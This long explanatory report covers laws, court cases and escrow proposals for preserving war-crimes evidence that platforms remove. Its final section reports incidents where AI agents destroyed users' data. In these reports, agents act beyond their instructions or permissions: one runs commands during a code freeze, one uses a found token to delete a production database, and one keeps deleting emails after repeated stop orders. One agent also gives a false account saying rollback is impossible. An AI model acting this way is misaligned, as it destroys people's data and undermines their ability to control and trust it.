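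This is little help to most war crimes investigators. A bystander's film of a government's air force bombing a bakery may be evidence of a war crime, but it is unlikely to qualify as terrorist content. Propaganda from an armed group on the EU's terrorist list is more likely to qualify, and a killing shown in it may be both a terrorist offence and a war crime.

Article 6 also leaves out many removals. It applies only when an authority orders the removal or when the platform acts under the "specific measures" that the regulation requires of services exposed to terrorist content. A service counts as exposed only after an authority formally decides that it is, for example because the service received two final removal orders within a year. Article 6 does not apply if a platform removes a video only because it breaks the company's own rule on graphic violence.

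A platform should preserve everything it removes under the regulation, including content it removes by mistake. The regulation excludes journalism, education, art and research from its definition of terrorist content, so a literal reading of the duty to preserve terrorist content would not cover a news clip that a classifier had mistaken for propaganda. But the six-month preservation period exists partly so that users can challenge such mistakes.

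The regulation is still in force. It called for the European Commission to evaluate it within three years. The list of subjects for that evaluation includes detection, safeguards against error, free expression and privacy, but not the preservation period.

### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The company has no duty to search for such material. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that deliberately fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

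A platform that submits the report must then preserve its contents for one year. The period was 90 days until May 2024, when the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) lengthened it. Congress amended the reporting rules again in December 2025 but did not change the period, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. The 90-day and 180-day periods given in the Human Rights Watch report of 2020 are out of date.

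The company must also keep other files that are reasonably accessible and may give context about the material or the person. This resembles the archivists' practice of keeping a whole folder. It matters because the company decides how much to put in the report. The company may keep the contents for longer than a year, but only to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. It must store them securely and limit which employees can open them.

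Possessing these images is normally a crime, but Congress requires companies to preserve them, out of public view, after reporting them, so that the police can use them. Illegal content therefore doesn't always have to be destroyed immediately. But a platform can't assume it may keep other illegal material unless a law gives it similar protection. In the United Kingdom, for example, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to help someone prepare an attack, unless the person has a reasonable excuse, which can include journalism or academic research. A platform or archive that holds bomb-making instructions should get legal advice before deciding to keep them.

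NCMEC is a private nonprofit, but federal law makes it the clearinghouse for these reports and requires it to make them available to law enforcement agencies. It can share what it receives only with recipients named in the law, including foreign police forces with an established relationship with US agencies or Interpol. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as a government body or agent under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant.

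The 2024 act also shields NCMEC's contractors from lawsuits and criminal charges, unless they are at least negligent. Contractors that store the images must encrypt them, limit access to as few employees as possible, and pass an independent security audit every year. Atrocity footage has no equivalent clearinghouse, though several groups have proposed an independent custodian for it.

### Who can see what an American platform has kept

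The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, bars companies that carry communications for the public from knowingly disclosing what those communications contain. Exceptions include disclosing a message with the sender's consent or in a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. US authorities can compel disclosure with a warrant. No exception covers international courts or human rights groups, so a company that discloses messages to them may be breaking the law.

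Platforms can share public posts more easily, because courts treat posting publicly as consent to disclosure. The law also protects account records, such as login times, less than the contents of messages.

The act also requires companies to preserve existing records for 90 days at the request of a US authority, which can renew the request for another 90. Foreign investigators can't impose this duty themselves, so they have to persuade a US authority to make the request or rely on the company to preserve the records voluntarily.

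### The Gambia's request to Facebook

In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts, 52 pages and one Instagram account in Myanmar, where the army had been killing and expelling the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Almost 12 million people had followed them. Facebook removed hundreds more pages and accounts in October and December. Some had harmless names such as "Let's Laugh Casually", but Facebook found that they were secretly linked to the military.

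According to Boasberg (2021), in *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc*, the copies Facebook kept of removed content stayed on the same servers and in the same format as before, which makes the removal a soft deletion. Facebook also told the court that it routinely stores removed communications in case a user successfully appeals.

The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide in November 2019 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. In June 2020 it asked a US court for the Facebook material, hoping to show that officials had spread hatred of the Rohingya. It also asked for records of Facebook's own investigation and testimony from a company representative. It relied on a law that lets US judges order a company in their district to produce evidence for a foreign or international case.

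Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui granted most of the request in September 2021. The decision depended on whether Facebook held the removed messages "for purposes of backup protection", because the Stored Communications Act protects copies held for that reason. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, Faruqui reasoned that a backup needs an original, and that Facebook's copy was now the only one. He also found that people who had posted publicly had consented to disclosure of those posts. He ordered Facebook to hand over unprivileged documents from its investigation, but refused the request for testimony as too burdensome. The American Society of International Law quoted him as saying that an update to the act was "sorely needed".

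That December, District Judge James Boasberg overturned the order as it applied to private pages and messages. By then Facebook had agreed to produce the public posts and the data attached to them. Boasberg read "backup" as a copy kept to prevent loss, whether or not the original still exists. He also worried that under Faruqui's reading, Facebook could end a user's legal protection by closing the account and then give the person's messages to anyone.

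Boasberg's second argument is stronger. If removal ended legal protection, people whose accounts Facebook had closed by mistake would also lose the privacy of their messages. The dictionary definitions are weaker evidence, since people use "backup" both for a spare copy and for the only copy left after a disk fails. But Boasberg's reading means that a platform can preserve evidence of genocide perfectly and still have no lawful way to give the private part of it to the country bringing the case, unless Congress adds an exception.

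The Gambia then argued that foreign officials were not "users" under the act, and that people who had broken Facebook's rules were not authorised users. Boasberg (2022), in *Republic of the Gam. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, rejected both arguments, noting first that the ban on disclosure does not mention users at all. Accepting the second argument would have revived his earlier concern, because a company could again remove someone's protection by deciding that they had broken its rules.

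Mealey's (2023) reported that in January 2023 the court approved an agreement settling part of the dispute over the posts and investigation documents. That August, according to Mealey's *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar's Acts Of Genocide* (2023), a judge approved a final judgment that both sides had accepted, closing the case after more than three years.

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a United Nations body that collects evidence for future prosecutions, had more success by asking Facebook directly. Facebook had preserved some of the material at the Mechanism's request, and by December 2021 it had handed over about 1.5 million pages of documents in 13 batches. According to Sidley's summary, these were limited public posts, because Facebook interpreted the consent exception narrowly.

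On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts. The Gambia had hoped to use the Facebook material to document hate speech by officials.

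An archive should save each post's audience setting at the moment of removal. Whether a company can disclose a post may depend years later on whether the user had made it public, and nobody can check that once the account is gone. It is less certain whether clips blocked during upload count as public, since the public never saw them. Faruqui looked at the user's intent, and by that test a clip the uploader had set to public should count as public.

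### When data protection law requires erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, which includes most videos of people and nearly all account records. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep such data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to defend it.

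People can also demand erasure. This right covers data that a company no longer needs or has processed unlawfully, among other cases. Both the uploader and the people shown in a video can use it, so a soldier who posted film of a killing could ask the platform to erase it. The company can refuse if it needs the data for one of several purposes, including:

- **Legal duties.** A law requires the company to keep the data, as Article 6 does for terrorist content.
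- **Legal claims.** Someone needs the data to bring or defend a claim.
- **Archiving and research.** Erasure would make public-interest archiving or historical research impossible or seriously harder.
- **Free expression.** The data are necessary for exercising freedom of expression and information.

The exception for legal claims works well once a case exists. It is harder to use for a video that nobody has yet connected with a crime, because the possibility of a future lawsuit would justify keeping almost anything. The archiving exception fits the purpose better, but the GDPR's introductory text describes archives as bodies with a legal obligation to acquire and preserve records. That description clearly covers a national archive but probably not a video platform. A platform would have a stronger argument if it kept only narrow classes of material, gave a reason for each retention period,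 and restricted access.

The conflict is clearest when a preservation period ends. For six months, the platform can answer an erasure request by citing Article 6. After that, it has to delete the material unless it has another reason to keep it. A platform that fears a fine will probably delete on schedule, so the intended minimum can become a maximum in practice.

Facebook was right in 2020 that the law limits how long it can keep removed content, but its handling of content from Myanmar suggests that companies have some freedom. In late 2021 it still had the material from 2018, which a UN body and a state had both requested. A specific request gives a company a defensible purpose for keeping content, which is one reason for investigators to send requests early.

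Uploaders have two other rights that can preserve a removed video. They can ask for a copy of their personal data, which should normally include their own removed posts if the platform still has them. If they need the data for a legal claim, they can ask the platform to restrict its use instead of erasing it. The platform then keeps the file in storage but can do little else with it. The quarantined state described earlier would meet such a request without new engineering. Platforms should mention both rights in the removal notice so that uploaders can use them before the file is erased.

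An erasure request should never trigger deletion automatically. A records officer should first check whether the file is under a legal hold, whether a preservation law covers it, and whether removing the requester's identity would satisfy the request. A bystander who wants her face removed from footage of an airstrike may not mind the platform keeping a version in which nobody can recognise her.

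### The Oversight Board's recommendation to Meta

No law specifically requires platforms to preserve atrocity evidence, so reformers have also tried persuasion. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, reviews the company's moderation decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations.

In *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that a video of captured soldiers should stay on Facebook behind a warning. The Board, which had already raised preservation in its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, also asked Meta to commit to preserving evidence of atrocities and serious human rights violations, and to sharing it with the competent authorities where appropriate. It said Meta's protocol should explain how preservation starts and ends, how long it lasts, how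 outsiders can request it, and how the company shares data with courts. It separately recommended that Meta publish the protocol.

Meta replied that August in *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023). It marked the first recommendation "implementing in part" and said it was in the final stages of developing a consistent approach that would allow it to keep atrocity evidence for longer than usual. It offered the Board a confidential briefing, but promised only to assess over the long term whether publication was feasible. It also warned that new ways of disclosing the material raised many legal and privacy problems. The outcome of The Gambia's request supports that warning.

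The Board had said it would consider the first recommendation implemented once Meta showed it the updated internal documents. Meta could therefore satisfy the Board without telling investigators anything, though they need to know how long they have and where to send a request. Meta may have good reason to keep some criteria secret, since people who want evidence destroyed could use them to avoid triggering a hold. Publishing a retention period and a contact address seems unlikely to create a similar risk.

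Meta also argued that its ordinary retention periods, which exist to allow for appeals, may often give investigators enough time. That may be true for police who are already following a suspect, but it is much less likely for a researcher who finds a dead link years after an attack. A company can also shorten or abandon a voluntary policy, and if the policy is secret, nobody outside the company would notice.

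### Months of preservation, years of investigation

| Material | Duty | Period | Who may obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content removed under the EU regulation | Preserve, with related data | 6 months, longer only during a legal challenge to the removal | Authorities investigating terrorist offences, and bodies reviewing the removal |
| Child sexual abuse material reported to NCMEC | Preserve the report's contents and nearby files | 1 year, longer if the company chooses | NCMEC, law enforcement, and courts through legal process |
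| Records named in a US authority's request | Preserve | 90 days, renewable for another 90 | US authorities with the required warrant or order |
| Other public posts removed under a platform's own rules | No general duty to preserve | The platform decides | Anyone the platform agrees to share them with, or a party with a US court order |
| Other private posts and messages | No general duty to preserve | The platform decides | US authorities with a warrant, or others with the user's consent |
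| Personal data covered by the GDPR | Erase when no longer needed, with exceptions | No fixed number | The person concerned can ask for a copy |

Most footage of war crimes falls into the fourth row. The fixed periods would often be too short even if they applied. Facebook removed the first Myanmar accounts in August 2018. If it had kept them for six months, they would have been gone by the end of February 2019, and if it had kept them for a year, by the end of August. The Gambia did not sue until November 2019 or ask for the material until the following June. Nick Waters found the crucial video in the Sabr Valley airstrike case four years after the attack.

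A law written for this purpose would have to cover material that platforms remove under their own rules, and require platforms to start preserving it without waiting for a request and keep it for years. The law would also need a matching exception in the Stored Communications Act, because otherwise platforms would be preserving private evidence that no international court could see.

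## Choosing who holds the removed material

A platform that keeps a removed video can later change its policy and delete it, and for most atrocity footage no law would prevent that. Several groups have therefore proposed preservation escrow, in which the platform deposits a copy with a custodian who releases it only on stated conditions, but they disagree about who the custodian should be. In mid-2023, Just Security's *Meta’s Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* judged that an international archive of this kind was "likely still years off", and none appears to have opened since.

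### The main proposals

*Digital Lockers*, a report by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, describes five models of archive and assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each, according to Human Rights Watch. *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted by Al Majalla, explains that existing evidence archives differ in who submits the material (platforms or outsiders), who holds it (a company or an outside body), whether the law requires companies to preserve it, and what the access rules are. For war crimes, the article recommends long storage periods. It also recommends letting human rights groups request preservation, because the governments that normally do so are often implicated.

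Human Rights Watch proposed an independent, nongovernmental body that would work like a restricted-access research library. Platforms would deposit public posts they had removed as extremist, along with other possible evidence of serious international crimes. This would include posts from networks of fake accounts like those linked to Myanmar's military. The body would need legal permission to hold this material. Unlike NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports, it would not be tied by statute to one government or required to notify the police automatically. A child protection worker told Human Rights Watch that NCMEC sometimes wrongly reported people to the police.

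The 2021 Knight First Amendment Institute paper *Platform Accountability Through Digital Poison Cabinets*, by John Bowers, Elaine Sedenberg and Jonathan Zittrain, proposes a sealed archive for removed posts and the platform's reasons for removing them. Vetted researchers could open it months or years later. The idea comes from German libraries. In the 16th century the Duke of Bavaria locked away hundreds of heretical books instead of destroying them, so that his court and its church allies could study their opponents' arguments. Such a collection became known as a *Giftschrank*, or poison cabinet. The proposed archive is mainly meant to let outsiders check how companies moderate, so the delay that protects users could be too long for a prosecutor.

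The closest thing to a working example is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which Tech Against Terrorism, a project with United Nations backing, launched in November 2020. Its staff and software collect terrorist material from public sources, verify it and alert the platforms where it appears. The archive holds 53,990 files, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes*. YouTube removed about five times that many videos for promoting violent extremism in the first quarter of 2020 alone, although the archive keeps only what its specialists have verified.

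Meta decided to keep the material itself. The *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2024) states that the company finished developing its new approach to retaining war crimes evidence in the first half of 2024. The announcement gave no retention period or criteria.

| | Who deposits | Who holds | Who may ask | Who pays | What releases an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch's proposal | Platforms | An independent nongovernmental body | Police, international investigators, rights groups, journalists and academics | Undecided | Accreditation and an approved purpose |
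| Poison cabinet | Platforms, and perhaps users | Preferably a group of libraries | Accredited researchers | Large platforms at first | Vetting, usually after a set delay |
| Terrorist content archive | Nobody; staff and software collect public material | Tech Against Terrorism | Platforms, researchers and civil society | Governments and industry | Approval as a user |
| Meta's own retention | Nobody; Meta keeps its own copy | Meta | Governments, courts and international investigators | Meta | A valid legal request, or Meta's own decision |

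In 2022 the University of Oxford, the International Bar Association and the Berkeley centre began a joint project on preserving social media evidence. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, the project started from the view that technology companies should not hold such evidence and do not want to. It planned to publish guidance and to assess whether an international investigator could be given the power to demand content directly from companies.

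*Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) proposes a permanent international investigative body. The United Nations has set up separate bodies for Syria, Iraq, Myanmar and Ukraine, each after the crimes had begun. A permanent body could set common standards for evidence and would already have staff when the next war started.

### How the candidates compare

Leaving the file with the platform is the fastest and cheapest option, because the platform already has the original upload and the account records. Alexa Koenig, who led the *Digital Lockers* work, told Thompson in *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence* that some ICC judges would prefer to receive evidence straight from the company, because the chain of custody would then run from uploader to company to court.

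The platform may also have an interest in the outcome of an investigation. UN investigators examined Facebook's part in spreading hatred of the Rohingya, so the company was holding evidence about itself. If Meta drops its voluntary retention policy, no one else holds the material. Platform custody therefore fails the tests of independence and survival, although it is much better than deleting the material after 90 days.

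Tech Against Terrorism is independent of any single platform but has close ties to governments. Canada, Spain, Switzerland, South Korea and the industry forum GIFCT have supported its archive, according to its *Transparency Report*. Its *Disrupting Terrorism since 2015* reports that the system now also alerts law enforcement to imminent threats. Those alerts may save lives, but someone who filmed their own government's soldiers might not want the footage in such a system. The organization's director promised in 2020 that nobody would be able to trace users' personal information through the archive. That protects uploaders, but it also means the archive lacks account data that a prosecutor may need to identify a suspect.

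United Nations bodies depend on the votes of states. Russia, for example, vetoed the renewal of the main body investigating chemical weapons attacks in Syria. Even a court can be an unreliable custodian. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia destroyed artefacts it held from Srebrenica, and relatives said it should have returned them to Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to de Jonge. An escrow agreement should name a successor, place a full encrypted copy with a second organisation, and forbid destruction without notice.

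Human Rights Watch's proposal is the most independent option, but it left funding, location and access rules to a later consultation. A library is a good alternative because it already has staff who manage restricted collections and is likely to outlast most companies. Neither would necessarily be slow, because the platform could deposit a sealed copy within minutes of removing a post and the custodian could decide later who may see it. International investigators would also save time if the custodian had accredited them in advance, because the ICC now sometimes has to ask the police in a member state to obtain a court order on its behalf.

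Accreditation can easily exclude the people closest to the events. Jihadology, an archive of jihadist material, accepts registrations from recognised email domains such as .edu and .gov, and makes exceptions at its discretion. READ, a resource on extremism that GIFCT (2026) supports, also requires an application. A Sudanese lawyer with an ordinary email address would depend on the reviewer's discretion. The Knight paper warns that defining researchers by their university posts favours Americans and Europeans. Koenig suggested working with respected human rights organisations in each country, which have language skills and local knowledge that war crimes investigators often lack. These organisations could also vouch for applicants.

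Koenig also said that campaigners had changed their minds. Around 2019 they wanted one large collection open to everyone, which lawyers opposed because some of the information could get people killed. By 2022 they wanted separate archives for public memory, legal evidence and social science. A custodian could avoid storing the same files three times by keeping each original once, under the strictest rules, and preparing blurred or anonymous copies for the other two uses.

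### Finding a clip that nobody knew about

Most of these arrangements work only if the investigator already knows what to ask for. Archives that collect from outside can also miss material. Mnemonic, which *Transitional Justice in the Absence of Transition* lists among the projects offering a safe haven for witnesses' data, can save only what its scripts reach before the platform removes it. *War crimes evidence deleted*, in the student magazine Pi Media, reports that platforms have also changed their technical interfaces without warning, crashing the systems of nonprofits that collect evidence. Witnesses with a web connection can send files to the ICC's own portal, OTPLink, but only if they know about it and still have the files.

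Only the platform can deposit a video that it blocked during upload. For investigators to find such a video, the platform would have to write an index entry before encrypting the file. The entry could give the likely place and date, the rule the video broke, a perceptual hash for matching copies and a short machine-written description, but no names. An investigator could then ask for everything the platform removed from a particular town in the two days after an airstrike. The custodian would reply with the number of matches and their index entries, and the investigator would formally request the videos that looked relevant.

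Human Rights Watch asked, but did not settle, how specific a request should have to be when no person had seen the content. If very broad requests are allowed, police could ask for every video of a protest and use the results to identify people in the crowd, but requiring police to name a link or an account would keep the unseen clips hidden. A search limited by place, time and type of crime seems a reasonable compromise, if it returns nothing about uploaders.

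In 2022, Koenig thought a similar approach was practical. Platforms already detect graphic content, so they could send whatever they remove from a given area and period to an archive for longer storage. But many clips have no reliable location, so this filter would miss some.

### Splitting the key among several holders

A custodian with the only key to an encrypted store can leak everything, lose everything or give in to a threat. Splitting the key reduces all three risks. The Bavarian State Library did this physically when it kept more than 2,900 erotic works, bought in 1819, in a cabinet that needed two separate keys. The digital design below is an illustration and not part of any proposal in the table above.

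Suppose five organisations each hold a share of the key, and any three of them can open the store. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses a curve whose value at x = 0 is the key. If the key is 7 and the curve is y = 7 + 2x + 3x², the five holders receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92.

Three holders can work out the value at x = 0. Their values, 12, 23 and 40, rise by 11 and then by 17, so each step is 6 larger than the one before. The step from x = 0 to x = 1 must therefore be 5, and 12 − 5 = 7. Two holders cannot do this, because a curve of this type can pass through their two points and any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

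Now suppose that each holder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised during some period, independently of the others. An attacker needs at least three shares:

- **Exactly three:** 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113 percent
- **Exactly four:** 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003 percent
- **All five:** 0.05⁵ = 0.00003 percent

The total is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single custodian. If each holder instead has a 5 percent chance of losing its share, the custodians lose access only when at least three shares are gone, which also has a chance of about 0.12 percent. Other thresholds reduce one risk at the expense of the other:

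| Shares needed | Chance that an attacker can open the store | Chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

With the same 5 percent risk per key, a thief would have had a 0.25 percent chance of getting both keys to the Bavarian cabinet, and the library would have had a 9.75 percent chance of losing at least one.

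These figures get worse over time if nobody replaces the shares. If the 5 percent is an annual risk, each share has a 40 percent chance of being stolen within ten years, and the chance that an attacker collects three of them rises to 32 percent. The holders can limit this risk by drawing a new curve every year with the same value at x = 0. Old shares don't fit the new curve, so a thief would have to steal three in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2 percent. The holders must destroy their old shares for this to work.

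Opening one video should not expose the rest. If each file has its own key, as described earlier, three holders can jointly unlock the key to one video without assembling the master key in one place. Splitting the master key cannot stop an approved investigator from leaking that video.

### Why the holders should be in different countries

The calculation assumes that the holders' risks are independent. If all five are in the same country, a single law or court order can force them all to hand over their shares. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one particular government does this to every holder on its territory. The total chance of exposure then rises from 0.12 percent to 0.14 percent if one holder is there, 0.40 percent if two are, and 2.1 percent if three or more are. With a three-of-five key, no country should therefore have more than two holders.

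The same government could destroy the archive instead. If it shut down three holders and seized their shares, the remaining two could never open the archive. Sanctions could have a similar effect without the government seizing anything. The American sanctions that led YouTube to close three Palestinian channels in 2025 would probably have made American custodians unwilling to deal with those groups too.

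A country that is safe now may not stay safe for the decades that a war crimes case can take. In *Justice-Ready Digital Public Infrastructure*, Banozic-Tang (2025) criticises the current governance of public digital systems for not planning for authoritarian reversals. Holders in different countries can also share a weakness if they all rent servers from one cloud company or run the same key software, so an escrow should vary its cloud companies and key software too.

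### Objections to escrow

The Knight paper warns that storing so much sensitive material in one archive would tempt attackers, that governments might sue for early access, and that an authoritarian state could use the archive to identify people who had posted speech it disliked. Archivists can also become targets. New Design Congress' *Memory in Uncertainty*, based on interviews with digital archivists in 2021 and 2022, found threats to their physical safety and legal position. Burns, in *Ukraine, Sudan, Syria, Yemen, America*, cites Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab as a case study of an archiving organisation that became a target.

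Platforms already hold all of this material for a while, so the danger exists without escrow, but escrow prolongs it by years and adds another place to attack. Split keys and holders in several countries reduce the added risk considerably, though they protect the files better than they protect the people who run the archive, whose names are usually public. Legislators could help by limiting what the police may obtain from an archive by warrant, as the Knight paper suggests.

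The people in the footage, and those who filmed it, may never have agreed to have it archived. The Knight paper gives the example of an 18-year-old who posts hate speech, regrets it and deletes it, but can't get it out of the archive. Victims have a stronger complaint, since they didn't post anything. Removing names may not protect people for long, because methods of identifying them will improve while the archive stays the same.

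Human Rights Watch replied with a precedent from Guatemala. In 2005 the government decided to open the archive of its national police, which holds nearly five miles of documents, photographs, tapes and disks. The public can now see the names and photographs of people the police arrested between 1881 and 1997. Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive argued that a society's right to know its own history can outweigh an individual's privacy. The argument is stronger for state records, many of them decades old, than for a video of a rape filmed last month. For recent material, the custodian should let approved users view files only on its premises and give the people shown in them a way to object. It should usually delay notifying an uploader who is a suspect, because notice would reveal the investigation.

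A harder objection is that escrow could become an excuse to remove more. A moderator who knows that a copy is safe may worry less about hiding a borderline video, and a company can tell critics that nothing has been lost, even though the public can no longer see the video. Bassim Razzo recognised his home in the coalition's film of a supposed car bomb factory because the film was public. He would never have found it in a sealed archive. East Germany kept material reflecting Western culture and ideology in poison cabinets, and many of its own researchers had almost no access to them.

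The best reply to the concern that archiving encourages excessive removal is that it also makes excessive removal easier to prove. Lumen, a Harvard project, collects takedown requests shared by Google, Wikipedia and other companies, and had more than 10 million by 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* used Lumen's data to investigate misuse of copyright complaints, after which Google reportedly restored more than 52,000 links. But this works only if researchers have real access to the archive. A platform's removal guidelines should not mention the archive, and the custodian should publish the number of deposits so that outsiders can see whether removals increase once escrow begins.

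Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for storage. Storing three copies of the 22 million videos in the earlier example would cost about $790,000 a year, which a $20 million endowment could cover by paying out 4 percent annually. Adding 20 staff at $100,000 each would raise the required endowment to about $70 million. For comparison, Meta added $30 million in 2024 to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, enough to extend the Board's funding through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Koenig has suggested a permanent endowment funded by social media companies and large governments. A single upfront payment would give donors less influence than annual grants, which they could threaten to withdraw. Small platforms could share the infrastructure without paying to build their own.

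### Why nobody has built one

Companies have little to gain from going first. The Knight paper points out that a company that opens an archive of its worst content provides evidence against itself, while its competitors keep theirs hidden. No employee wants to approve a project whose legal risks may last for decades. Koenig listed copyright, national security and privacy among the unresolved problems. War crimes are also hard to define precisely enough for software to recognise them, though the *Foreign Affairs* article suggested starting with clear cases such as mass killings and chemical attacks.

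Outside pressure has produced only partial results. In May 2022, four members of the US Congress wrote to the heads of YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Meta asking them to archive evidence of war crimes. Meta says it has worked on the problem since 2019 and has funded related activities. Its 2024 retention approach may preserve a great deal, but outsiders can't check. The Oversight Board's annual report doesn't list the approach among the main changes Meta made in response to recommendations. The report also counts 47 recommendations that Meta said it had carried out or already followed, but for which it published no evidence.

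A limited escrow could start without new legislation. The Knight paper suggests piloting one on a single narrow topic and letting users donate content through the tools they already use to report abuse. A platform could put a similar option in its removal notices that lets the uploader send the original file to an archive with one click. Because US law allows a company to disclose a message with the sender's consent, the option could cover private posts as well as public ones. An uploader who is dead or under arrest can't respond to a notice, so the platform should also offer an account setting that deposits any video the platform later removes.

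## How AI agents have destroyed their users' data

An AI agent can delete its owner's data in seconds, usually without the retention period that lets platforms reverse mistaken deletions. Since mid-2025, users have reported losing databases, project files and email to agents they had asked to do something else. Most of these accounts are the users' own, and later reporting has corrected some of them. A broadcaster investigated one widely repeated case and found that no agent was involved.

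### A live database at Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had put the project under a code freeze, so nothing in the live system should have changed. Fortune reported that the agent ran unauthorised commands and that it later attributed this to database queries that came back empty. The agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune does not give the exact command.

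The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system, and building a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

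### Nine seconds at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of the product. The fullest account is by the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

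1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch that stopped its work.
2. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give orders to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes.
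4. The agent sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request. Railway's system carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

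On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard already stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that skipped this delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

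Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that the company had not made it obvious which to choose. Most of the narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a program can reach but not what it can do there, so Crane's complaint is at least partly right. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

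### About 48,000 project files, September 2026

A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair a Windows program that analyses historical stock options data. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh required the agent to rebuild the "mirror", the test copy of the project.

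According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project, and in 103 seconds it deleted 48,218 of the developer's working files along with 7,332 files from the mirror.

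The script also damaged the folder in which Git, a version control system, stores a project's history. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had the files' contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. All of this comes from his own analysis, which nobody has independently confirmed. He published it in a Reddit post that had disappeared by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. None of the reports mentions a recovery.

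### Lecture notes, an inbox and a television series

On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, then went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Two days later, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* that he had recovered everything through Dropbox, a file storage service. Cross (2026) says in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the copies came from Dropbox's record of earlier versions. Cross adds that the model and the way it reached Baude's files have not been disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude misread the request or a tool malfunctioned.

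In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her main inbox, it removed more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Screenshots that Willison describes on his blog show her ordering it to stop three times in three minutes while it continued. She had to run to the computer to shut it down.

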